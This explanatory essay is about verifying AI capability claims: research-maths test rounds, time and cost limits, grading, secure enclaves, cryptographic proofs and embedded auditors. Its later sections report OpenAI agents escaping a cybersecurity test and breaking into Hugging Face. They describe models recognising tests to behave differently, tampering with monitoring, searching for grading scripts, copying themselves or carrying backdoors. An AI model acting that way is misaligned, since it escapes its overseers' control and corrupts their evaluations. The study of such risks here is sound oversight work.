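| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6, with one answer missing | $3,186 | 22.9 hours |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | 23.1 hours |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | 5.8 hours |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | 7.8 hours |

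Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed, including five rated essentially flawless. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution, but no single system passed all seven.

Press accounts of the top score are less definite. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best system "six or seven" correct answers. The uncertainty comes from problem 6, which ProofCouncil did not answer because of repeated errors in OpenAI's service. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have passed, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem. First Proof announced in October that ProofCouncil's nine correct answers were two more than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the verdicts support six.

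According to a footnote, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and the organisers did not record how long it took. ProofCouncil would have beaten it by six to four if the rules had forbidden retries, and probably by seven to five if they had allowed retries for everyone. The ranking is the same in both cases, but under a contract with a pass mark of five, whether ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed would have depended on a server error. The Princeton team also reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run, so its score of one is weak evidence about the underlying model.

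The grading rule had an even larger effect. A correct proof got at least "minor revisions", however badly it cited other people's work. ProofCouncil's passing solution to problem 2 followed a published paper line by line in places, including its labels, without citing it. The referees flagged missing references in four of the system's six passing solutions, so ProofCouncil would have scored two if the rule had required proper attribution.

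The referees also saw errors that an automatic marker could easily have missed. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem. On problem 5, it presented a complete proof, but the proof was flawed because it cited a result as holding everywhere when the result holds only almost everywhere. The referees noted that solutions generally treated routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* quotes Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project with Rachel Ward, on "how hard it is to check these solutions".

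The June round reversed how the spot-check had divided the work. The organisers ran the systems and experts wrote at least 78 referee reports, while OpenAI supplied a model and a prompt. First Proof pays for some of this work with unrestricted donations from AI companies whose systems it tests, including OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not use the donations to pay its editors.

### October: a penalty for wrong answers

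First Proof tested five systems between 2 and 5 October 2026, again on ten unpublished problems, this time with proofs of up to 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours for the whole set and no interactive human help. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade the anonymous answers, and the results appeared on 14 October.

The referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness ran from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or an openly partial answer scored zero. In June, a system had faced no penalty for presenting a doubtful proof as complete, although the referees had to spend time checking it. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with a 40% chance of being right has an expected score of −0.2, so a system does better to leave the question blank.

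First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it tested directly, answered seven. Jiang and colleagues report scores of four for MerLean, three for Siege and zero for Humanize. Siege is a harness that Anthropic built around Claude Opus 5.5. Humanize uses Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

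*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege left five problems blank. Siege therefore passed three of the five it attempted, while Astra passed seven of ten. In the headline count, a blank scores the same as a wrong answer, although anyone who has to read the answers would prefer a blank.

Comparisons between the systems need care, partly because three of the five, including the top two, could search the web. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) also lists Astra, alone or with other models, as powering three of the five systems. Astra scored seven from a single call per problem, nine inside ProofCouncil and four inside MerLean, so a harness can apparently lower a model's score as well as raise it. The organisers conclude from Humanize's score of zero that open-weight systems are far behind. That may be true, but they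 tested only one open-weight model in one harness, and it might have scored higher in another.

The scores also make the improvement since June look clearer than it is. OpenAI's entry went from five to seven while its cost fell from $117 to $36, but the problems were new and the referees used a different scale. Jiang and colleagues advise against pooling the two rounds into one success rate. Nine of the survey's authors helped develop or lead UCLA's June entry, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

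The separate scores for writing and citation show that a problem can count as "solved" even when the solution is poorly written or cited. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average marks for exposition. An auditor checking the claim "writes publishable proofs" would have reached a much lower figure than nine out of ten.

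### What a deadline rules out

A time limit rules out human help only if a person would need longer than the limit. The contributors' notes from June show how much the time people need can vary. Two mathematicians spent four to five months on problem 6. Problem 7's contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement that turned out to be false, then found a counterexample almost at once. An expert seeing problem 6 for the first time would be unlikely to solve it in 24 hours, but a good topologist could have solved problem 7 within a few hours. The eight days allowed in February left even more time for human help, which is one reason nobody could settle the arguments about it.

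In June the organisers had a better safeguard, because they controlled the computers that ran the harnesses. But the models ran on their developers' servers, where outsiders could not observe them. For the models, timing is still useful evidence against hidden human help, and the measured response time is stronger evidence than the deadline. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro averaged about 39 minutes per problem over the nine problems with recorded times, so a hidden team of mathematicians would have had to work remarkably fast.

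aCAPTCHA, a protocol from March 2026, takes this idea further by setting a time limit that humans cannot meet. Suppose a model answers a certain type of question in five seconds and the quickest person needs two minutes. If the limit is 20 seconds, a correct answer almost certainly came from a machine. But a person could still have written the machine's instructions the day before. The method also needs tasks that machines do much faster than people, and on which a few seconds are enough. It can show that software is answering, but not whether the software can do a week of research.

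A deadline does not limit the help that people build into a system beforehand. A harness may contain an expert's advice on solving problems in a given field, which may have taken months to write. Much of this is ordinary elicitation, and an auditor testing an "at least this able" claim should usually allow it. The help becomes a problem when it is specific to the test. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, after experts had translated the problems into formal language for them. The developers disclosed this, but a claim that the systems could take the examination unaided would have been false.

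Published work is another form of human help. Three systems passed problem 2 in June, all by adapting the contributor's earlier proof of a related result. He had phrased the question so that nobody could apply that result directly, and he expected that an AI might have to recognise that the earlier paper was relevant and translate its argument. Adapting a proof takes mathematical skill, but a different skill from finding the central idea. He wrote that someone who had never seen the earlier proof might work on the problem for years.

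A short test also leaves less time for problems to leak, although they can leak well before it starts. In February's preliminary trials the organisers turned off the option to share their data for training, but Google still kept the conversations for three days and OpenAI for 30. In June the organisers used services that retained nothing. Even so, contributors, editors and referees knew some of the problems for weeks before the test. A problem is also no longer entirely secret once the first system has sent it to a company's server, so an auditor who tests several systems built on the same company's model should start them all at the same time.

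### Hours, dollars and working days

Wall-clock time is how long the auditor waits, and it is a poor measure of how much work the machines do, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. A hundred copies running for an hour use about as much compute as one copy running for a hundred hours, but only the hundred copies meet a one-day deadline.

A deadline can restrict very little, as the largest known effort of this kind shows. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Jiang and colleagues relay the company's account that about 10,000 agents worked at once for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that a model writes. At that rate, a 24-hour run would provide 27 years of agent time and about 35 billion tokens. ProofCouncil's logs for June record 19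 million tokens. The June rules set no limit on tokens, so they would have permitted the larger run if it used public models.

A limit on computing cost is more direct, and changing it can change the verdict. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, contains 68 problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (2.9%) with a limit of $300 or 72 hours on each. It reportedly solved five (7.4%) across all attempts, which together cost more than $220,000. That is over ten times the cost of one run through the set at $300 per problem, which would be at most $20,400. A claim that Astra solves at least 5% of the set would fail on the first result and pass on the second.

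Both results can be correct, because they apply to different budgets. A university department with a few hundred dollars for each problem should look at the first. A government that wants to know what a well-funded group could achieve should look at the second, and might want a test with an even larger budget. The second figure also combines successes from separate attempts, so it doesn't measure the probability that one more attempt will succeed.

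First Proof's results show how quickly the returns on extra spending can fall. In June, UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the model it was built on, at 41 times the cost. In October, ProofCouncil passed two more problems than Astra alone and cost $1,852 more, or $926 for each extra pass. This second comparison is rough because ProofCouncil also used other models and the two systems worked differently. The organisers already worry that access to computing could become a barrier to basic research in mathematics.

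A dollar limit also has weaknesses. Prices change, so $300 may buy much more computing next year. A developer can charge itself less than it charges customers, and a team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has to estimate what the run cost. Counting tokens avoids some of these problems, but a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. An auditor can limit both time and money and publish how much of each the system used.

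Human working time, or how long a person needs for a task, is different again. It can mislead when used, as it often is, to describe how hard a task is for AI. Among the June problems, problem 6 had taken two people several months, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced an essentially flawless solution for $11. Problem 4 had taken its author about two weeks at a third of his working time, or roughly three full days. No system came close to solving it, although ProofCouncil spent $951 on the attempt, more than it spent on any other problem.

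The capability claim should therefore state the limits on time, cost and human input separately. "Solves research problems in a day" could describe a $36 run or one that uses a building full of computers. An auditor can test the claim "Solves at least half of the problems in this class within 24 hours, for at most $500 in total and with no human input". The deadline should also leave some slack. ProofCouncil and UCLA's harness finished with about an hour to spare in June, and a slow server could have made either of them lose answers for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability.

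### Who marks the answers

The 2025 IMO shows what official grading adds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Former medallists recruited by OpenAI graded its answers, while the contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's with the same marking scheme they used for students. OpenAI's score may well have been right, since other mathematicians could read its solutions, but a company that chooses its own graders also decides whether to disclose a bad result.

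Official marks still cover only the answers. The IMO stated at the time that it could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing they had used and whether people had been involved. Checking the methods requires someone independent to run the system or watch the run, as First Proof did from June onwards. This matters even when everyone agrees on the marks. For the 2024 result, Google DeepMind reported that its systems had needed up to three days for some problems, while the students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

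Choosing the problems is as important as marking the answers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 719 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. It reported posing about 4,000 problems and selecting from the output. Jiang and colleagues point out that a success rate can't be calculated from these numbers. The families contain overlapping results, and nobody outside the company knows how hard the problems were or how it made the selection. First Proof used only ten problems, but outsiders chose them before the test and published every result, including the failures.

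Some developers also withhold the evidence. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. There may be good reasons to check such a proof before releasing it, but others can't verify the company's claim until they can read the proof.

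Marking by computer would make these tests much cheaper, and it looks most feasible in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean checks every logical step of a proof written in its language, but it doesn't check whether the formal statement being proved matches the intended one. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. An auditor could avoid this by writing the formal statement before the test, but that is practical only where the proof assistant already contains the field's definitions. Many areas of research don't yet have them.

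Another low-effort option is to let a language model do the marking. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a run of a new harness on the October problems in which a second model compared the results with the published answers. According to the paper, these grades compare statements and do not review proofs. A system that reached the right conclusion through a false lemma could pass such a check, and false lemmas were among the most common reasons for rejection in June. For now, research-level proofs need expert readers, and First Proof had to find thirty for each round it graded.

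## The case for cryptographic protection of the test and the model

First Proof's organisers tested their June problems on AI services that promised to keep no data, and they took each company's word for which model was answering. They could do little to check either promise. Supporters of cryptographic protection want to replace such promises with technical guarantees.

An audit needs a guarantee that the developer cannot see the questions, and another that the answers come from the stated model. One guarantee doesn't provide the other, because a developer could answer secret questions with a different model from the one it sells, or run the stated model on questions it had already used in training.

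### Hashed answers

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a slightly different text gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its hash. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing the passwords themselves.

The Hashmarks proposal applies this to tests on dangerous subjects, where publishing the answers would amount to publishing a manual. Several experts write questions with short answers and hash the answers. Each expert also answers the others' questions and hashes those answers. The auditor keeps only the questions on which the experts' hashes match, so it can assemble a test without learning the answers. It publishes the questions in plain text beside the hashed answers. A developer can then mark its own system by hashing the system's answers and comparing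 them with the published hashes.

The method fails when a question has few possible answers, because anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. A yes-or-no question takes at most two tries. The proposal slows this down with a deliberately slow hash function, which takes about a minute per try on one processor core at the suggested settings. It also mixes the question into each hash, so hashes computed for one question can't be reused for another. At that rate, trying every answer takes four minutes for a multiple-choice question with four options and less than 17 hours for a whole number from 0 to 999. For a 12-digit number, it could take 1.9 million years on one core, or 190 years on 10,000 cores.

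The answers must therefore be hard to guess and exact, since even a different spelling gives a different hash. A long number can meet both conditions, but a five-page proof can't, because two correct proofs will almost never match word for word.

Hashmarks also leave the questions visible. Because the developer marks its own system, it can report a better or worse result than it got, and an auditor can't confirm which system produced the answers. The method helps a developer learn what its own model can do, but it is of little use to an outside auditor.

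An auditor can make better use of hashes as commitments, which let it prove later that it didn't change the answer key after reading the submissions. It hashes each answer together with a long random number, publishes the hash, and reveals the answer and the number after the deadline. Even a yes-or-no answer stays secret until then, because nobody can test the two possibilities without the random number. For the same reason, the developer can't use the hash to mark its own system. When there are few possible answers, a published hash can't both allow self-marking and keep the answer secret.

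### How an enclave keeps two secrets

Questions that an auditor sends through a developer's ordinary service arrive in plain text, even if the contract requires the developer to delete them later. The auditor could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but developers rarely hand over their most valuable weights. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer to which the auditor can send its questions and the developer can send its weights.

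*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the protection works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives from them a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate key that encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. A machine's owner who inspects the enclave's memory finds only encrypted data.

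Encryption alone doesn't tell the auditor what software is running inside. For this it needs remote attestation, which works as follows:

1. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before passing control to it, so the hashes cover everything from the firmware to the application.
2. The auditor sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
3. The enclave returns a signed report containing the hashes, the random number and a new key for an encrypted connection.
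4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. It sends its questions only if everything matches.

The random number shows that the report is new, and the connection key ensures that the questions go to the enclave that produced it. The comparison is useful only if the auditor knows which hashes to expect. If the software has a reproducible build, anyone can compile the public source code, get an identical file and calculate its hash. Otherwise the auditor learns that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

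Cloud companies originally offered enclaves to protect a customer from the owner of the machine. In an audit, the enclave must also protect two users from each other. Both can check the same attestation report, but each also needs to know that the other's code won't copy its secrets out of the enclave. That code may be confidential too. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. These functions can do calculations but can't send data anywhere.

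### The pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this as the first test of a proprietary, frontier-class model in which the developer couldn't see the prompts and the evaluator couldn't see the weights. The term "frontier-class" is generous, since Flash-Lite is one of the company's smaller models and ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

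AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI verification, used confidential prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

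1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and analysis code.
2. One side starts the enclave, which in the pilot was on Google Cloud. The only extra power this gives it is to switch the enclave off.
3. Each side requests the signed report and checks it.
4. If the two sets of code need to fit together, the sides exchange mock versions of the model or the test, which contain nothing confidential.
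5. Both upload their code and secrets over encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from any blacked-out parts, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the results to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's responses, and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the uploads and approvals.

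Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot can't be used to judge how safe Flash-Lite is. It does show that two organisations were willing to trust an enclave with real secrets, which is new. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 rehearsal in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material. GPT-2, an old open model, stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the secret test. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the run. In the 2026 pilot, too, legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing.

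The computing overhead matters more in a timed audit. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports an overhead of 6.7% for ordinary use of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, and 33.4% when the evaluators used tools that record the model's internal states. Those tools greatly increased the traffic between the main processor and the graphics chips, and the enclave has to encrypt that traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, sells enclave services.

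If an audit needs 20 hours of computing, an overhead of 6.7% adds about 80 minutes, while one of 33.4% extends the audit to almost 27 hours, past a one-day deadline. A system with a fixed time for each task would also get less done than it does outside the enclave. The parties should either extend the time limit to compensate or specify in the claim that it covers the slower version.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

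The pilot did not meet all the conditions of its design. Gemini's software depended on proprietary components, and the team judged that replacing them would take too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect all the code, and the list of permitted functions couldn't cover it. Trask and colleagues write that AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because building it requires private signing keys. Google publishes the expected hashes, however, and an external party validates the build process.

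Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to be safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against its users. In the pilot, the cloud provider was also the developer of the model under test. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither the developer nor the tester controlled the machine. An auditor could ask for the same arrangement, though a developer may not want to put its best model on a competitor's computers.

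Experience elsewhere shows that much depends on careful engineering. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems the security firm found in that system, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy protection. It also describes the fixes, but an auditor without a specialist security review might not have known about the problems. Census Labs' *challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for ai* reports tests on A3 machines, the type the pilot used. The basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but some of the firmware had no public source code to compare with its hash.

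The term "double-blind" is also only partly accurate. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who received the drug. AVERI's staff knew that they were grading Google's model. Deciding whether a response is harmful takes some judgment, and graders might be more lenient or stricter with a company they know. If 40 of 1,000 responses were borderline and graders changed their verdicts on half of them in the same direction because they knew the company, the measured rate would shift by 2 percentage points. In First Proof's June round, the referees saw animal names instead of the systems' names. An auditor that tests several models could mix the responses and remove the labels before grading.

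The pilot went a long way towards keeping the questions secret, but it did much less to establish which model the public receives. Attestation identified the software in the enclave, but Google supplied the weights and knew they were for an audit. To connect the results to the public Gemini service, someone would have to compare a fingerprint of those weights with one from the machines that serve users, and Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison.

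### Why an ordinary interface cannot identify a model

The model's name in a reply is only a label that the provider's server adds. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers with black-box access would find it hard to detect a cheaper substitute. *NanoZK* (2026) also counts heavily compressing the model and reusing stored answers as forms of substitution, and notes that only contracts currently deter them.

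Asking the model what it is doesn't help. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* reports that users of one anonymous model made about 300 attempts to make it reveal its identity, and none produced a credible answer. It also cites an audit of unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, in which 45.83% of checks on the models' identity failed. This suggests that a brand name is weak evidence of what a server is running. It doesn't show that developers substitute models, because the developers don't run these services and a failed check may be an error in the checking method.

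Measuring the success rate again doesn't help much either. Suppose the audited model solves 80% of tasks and a cheaper one solves 76%. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, as large as the difference between the models. An auditor can learn more by comparing individual answers with those of a trusted copy of the original model.

*Trust from afar*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this approach with GPT-2. The auditor has a trusted copy of the model and sends challenges to a remote model that is supposed to be identical. The study counts how many queries the auditor needs to detect a model that has been trained further, compressed, made to adapt its behaviour to the challenge, or given a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input.

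Detection depended more on the choice of challenges than on the kind of alteration. One model that switched its behaviour passed every test made of repeated words, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A model with a backdoor passed all the ordinary types of challenge, but a question designed around the trigger exposed it at once. An auditor would not normally know the trigger, so they could not usually rely on such a question.

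The number of questions an auditor needs depends heavily on which questions it chooses. If two models answer 1% of ordinary questions differently, an auditor needs 299 random questions for a 95% chance of finding a difference. If the auditor can find a type of question on which the models differ half the time, five questions of that type are enough. These figures assume that each model always gives the same answer to the same question, which is often not true of commercial services.

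*Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test can, on its own, rule out a switch of models during the audit. The test uses only the answers the auditor receives. If those all come from the reference model, they will match the reference even if other users are getting a different model. Asking more questions doesn't solve this. The limit resembles the one Couteau and colleagues proved for spot-checks, where an auditor can't distinguish two cases that give it identical evidence.

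The auditor in the experiment also had a trusted copy of the model to compare with, because anyone can download GPT-2. Auditors would rarely have this advantage in practice, since outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed commercial model. They would have to record reference answers during a supervised test, perhaps in an enclave, and hope that the model's later answers were stable enough to compare.

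### Proving which model gave an answer

*Trust from afar* therefore proposes adding a zero-knowledge proof to each response. Before the audit, the developer publishes a commitment to its weights. Each proof then shows that the answer came from running the committed weights on that question, and the auditor can check it without seeing the weights. After the audit, customers can check the answers they receive against the same commitment.

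*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) describes how a developer can prove once that a committed model achieved a certain score on a test, and then prove for each new response that the same weights produced it. A customer who checks both proofs doesn't have to trust the developer about either the score or the model.

A verifier can check a huge calculation without repeating it. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns directly takes a billion multiplications. To check a claimed result, the verifier can multiply the second table by a random column of zeros and ones, multiply the first table by the column that results, and compare the answer with the claimed result multiplied by the same random column. This takes about three million multiplications,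 and a wrong result passes with a probability of at most one half. Repeating the check with 20 random columns lowers that probability to less than one in a million and takes only 60 million multiplications. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks and add steps that hide the numbers.

The developer has to do far more work than the verifier, which until recently made the method impractical for anything but toy models. *Trust the Process* (2024) reports that generating a proof took about 3 to 29 minutes for small versions of nanoGPT, a simple program for training GPT-type language models.

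Newer systems can handle much larger models, but their proofs are still large and slow to check. *Sable* (2026) reports proofs of 106 to 477 mebibytes for the three language models it covers, each taking 19 to 56 seconds to check on one processor core. At one proof per answer, a 100-task audit would produce 10 to 47 gibibytes of proofs and take the auditor between half an hour and an hour and a half to check. That would be tolerable for an audit, but few customers would download hundreds of mebibytes with every reply. *Sable*'s proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge: they reveal parts of the calculation, so the present system suits only models whose weights are already public.

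*FlashProve-Next* (2026) raises a more basic objection to full zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs apply to a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, whereas commercial services use rounded decimals, which are faster. The two versions usually choose the same next token, but they may differ in long texts or when the choice is close. When they differ, an honest developer can't prove its own answer. If they differed on an average of one token in 10,000, about 63% of 10,000-token answers would contain at least one difference. A timed audit using this protocol would then have poor completeness, meaning that it would reject many true claims. The developer could serve the whole-number version to everyone, but it would have to accept any resulting loss of speed or quality.

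Even a perfect proof covers less than a capability claim usually does. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes a proof that guarantees only that the weights are the same. GPT-6 Astra solved fewer of First Proof's October problems inside the MerLean harness than on its own, though a proof about the weights could be valid in both cases. A customer who wants the audited performance also needs the audited harness, tools and computing budget, so the developer would have to commit to those too.

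### Enclaves and samples instead of proofs

A developer could avoid the overhead of proofs by serving its customers from enclaves, with attestation that identifies the weights as well as the software. *FlashProve-Next* objects that this only moves the trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware. The method is also unavailable on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a company that relies on those would have to change its hardware. A signed statement from the provider that it used the right model is easy to produce, but it comes from the party that the auditor wants to check.

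*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes a compromise until zero-knowledge proofs become practical. The developer keeps detailed records of what its computers did and publishes commitments to them. The auditor then picks records at random, and the developer enters them into a secure environment that both sides have reason to trust. The environment reruns the calculations. This resembles the spot-check from interactive proofs. If 2% of the responses came from a different model, 149 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

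The commitments must cover all the relevant traffic, or the auditor will be sampling from an incomplete list. To ensure this, the proposal uses recording devices on the network connections and physical monitoring of the site. Governments that don't trust each other might accept such intrusion, but it seems excessive for a customer who wants to know whether a programming tool works. For ordinary commercial claims, enclaves currently seem more practical, even though they require trust in a manufacturer rather than in mathematics alone.

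### When a certified model fails on new data

A valid proof can still mislead the people who rely on it. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, examined schemes in which a developer uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify its model's accuracy, fairness or protection of private data. They show that a dishonest developer could get a model certified as over 99% accurate on the audit data when it is less than 30% accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as designed, and the proofs correctly established how the committed model performed on the audit data, but the auditor wanted to know how it would perform on new data.

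The schemes failed because the developer could learn some or all of the test data before committing to a model. A commitment prevents later changes, but it can't show that the model was independent of the test. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurance company that saves money by rejecting claims. An auditor certifies that the company's model judges the test claims accurately, and the company then proves to every customer that it is using the certified model. Both statements are true, yet the model may misjudge most real claims.

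Certificates of privacy failed for a different reason. The developer could prove that it had followed an approved training method, but the method protects people only if the training data meets certain conditions, which the proof didn't cover. Luck and colleagues also found that statistical comparisons between the training data and the audit data don't reliably reveal when those conditions aren't met.

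Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The descriptions of three of the six lack the detail needed for a definite judgment, but the review includes them because they suggest using public datasets. Luck and colleagues use decision trees in their detailed examples, which are much simpler than language models, though they report that the problem affects other types of model as well.

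Luck and colleagues fix this mostly by changing the order of steps. The developer commits to its model first, and the auditor then tests it on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. They prove that a model which passes this way will also have the certified property on new data from the same source, up to a small error that the parties can calculate. Even a short test can catch an extreme case, since a model that is right 30% of the time has less than one chance in 500 million of answering at least 19 of 20 new questions correctly. Telling 80% accuracy from 75% would still take hundreds of questions.

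The same reasoning rules out public test sets, as well as private ones that the developer has largely learned from earlier audits. Luck and colleagues therefore expect a reliable system of audits to need a continuous supply of new data. This is easy when a program can generate the tasks, but expert-written problems are much harder to replace. If an enclave kept such problems secret and released only the overall score, an auditor might be able to use the same ten for several developers, instead of retiring them after one round as First Proof does.

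## The case for auditors inside the company

An enclave can keep an auditor's questions secret and identify the software that answers them, but the developer still chooses which model to submit and when. A fourth group of specialists thinks such a test misses the greatest risks, which may come from unfinished models or from how a company supervises its own systems. They would rely on embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee.

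### What a test of the final version misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) states this view most strongly. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Until recently, outside evaluators often received a model only shortly before its public release, when the company's own staff may already have been using it for a long time. Apollo worries that a model with aims its developer didn't intend could start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Its main example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before there was a final version to test.

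Apollo also argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. Auditors can't learn from questioning a model whether the company monitors every copy in use, or what its staff do after an alarm.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for testing earlier, but weaker evidence for putting auditors inside the company, because remote access to unfinished models might also have exposed the behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Procedures are much harder to examine remotely, because an evaluator needs internal records and staff who can explain them.

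### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model with this ability that is also capable of deception could behave well during a test and differently once in use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports an evaluation awareness rate of 20.6% in an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, and 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Since these are different models, the figures don't show how quickly awareness grows within one system. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, also reported that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed the awareness and less common when they added it. This finding matters more than the rates because it suggests that models behave better when they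 think someone is testing them.

New questions prevent a model from recalling the answers, but a self-contained task with precise instructions and a time limit still looks like a test. Suppose a model tampers with its monitoring in 10% of tasks when it believes the work is real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20.6% of the challenges, the auditor will measure a tampering rate of about 7.9%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate will be 1%, and 60 challenges will have only a 45% chance of revealing any tampering. Using thousands of challenges would measure the 1% more precisely, but the model would still tamper in 10% of tasks in ordinary use.

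The effect is less serious for a claim that a model is "at least this able", because deliberate underperformance would only lower the score. However, Hobbhahn also describes models that search for the grading script during a test, which could raise the score.

### What weights, data and documents add

The case for deeper access is older than the current interest in embedded evaluators. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send queries miss much of the information they need.

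An auditor with access to a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and use this to find inputs that cause failures, usually far more efficiently than by trial and error. The auditor can also study the model's internal states, or train it a little further to see whether a hidden ability appears. Training data, code, internal test results and other documents help the auditor trace a problem to its source and focus tests on likely weaknesses.

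Later work supports some of these points better than others. Evaluation awareness has strengthened the case for examining internal states, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. Apollo cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that used steering, which means changing a model's internal states while it runs and observing the effect on its behaviour.

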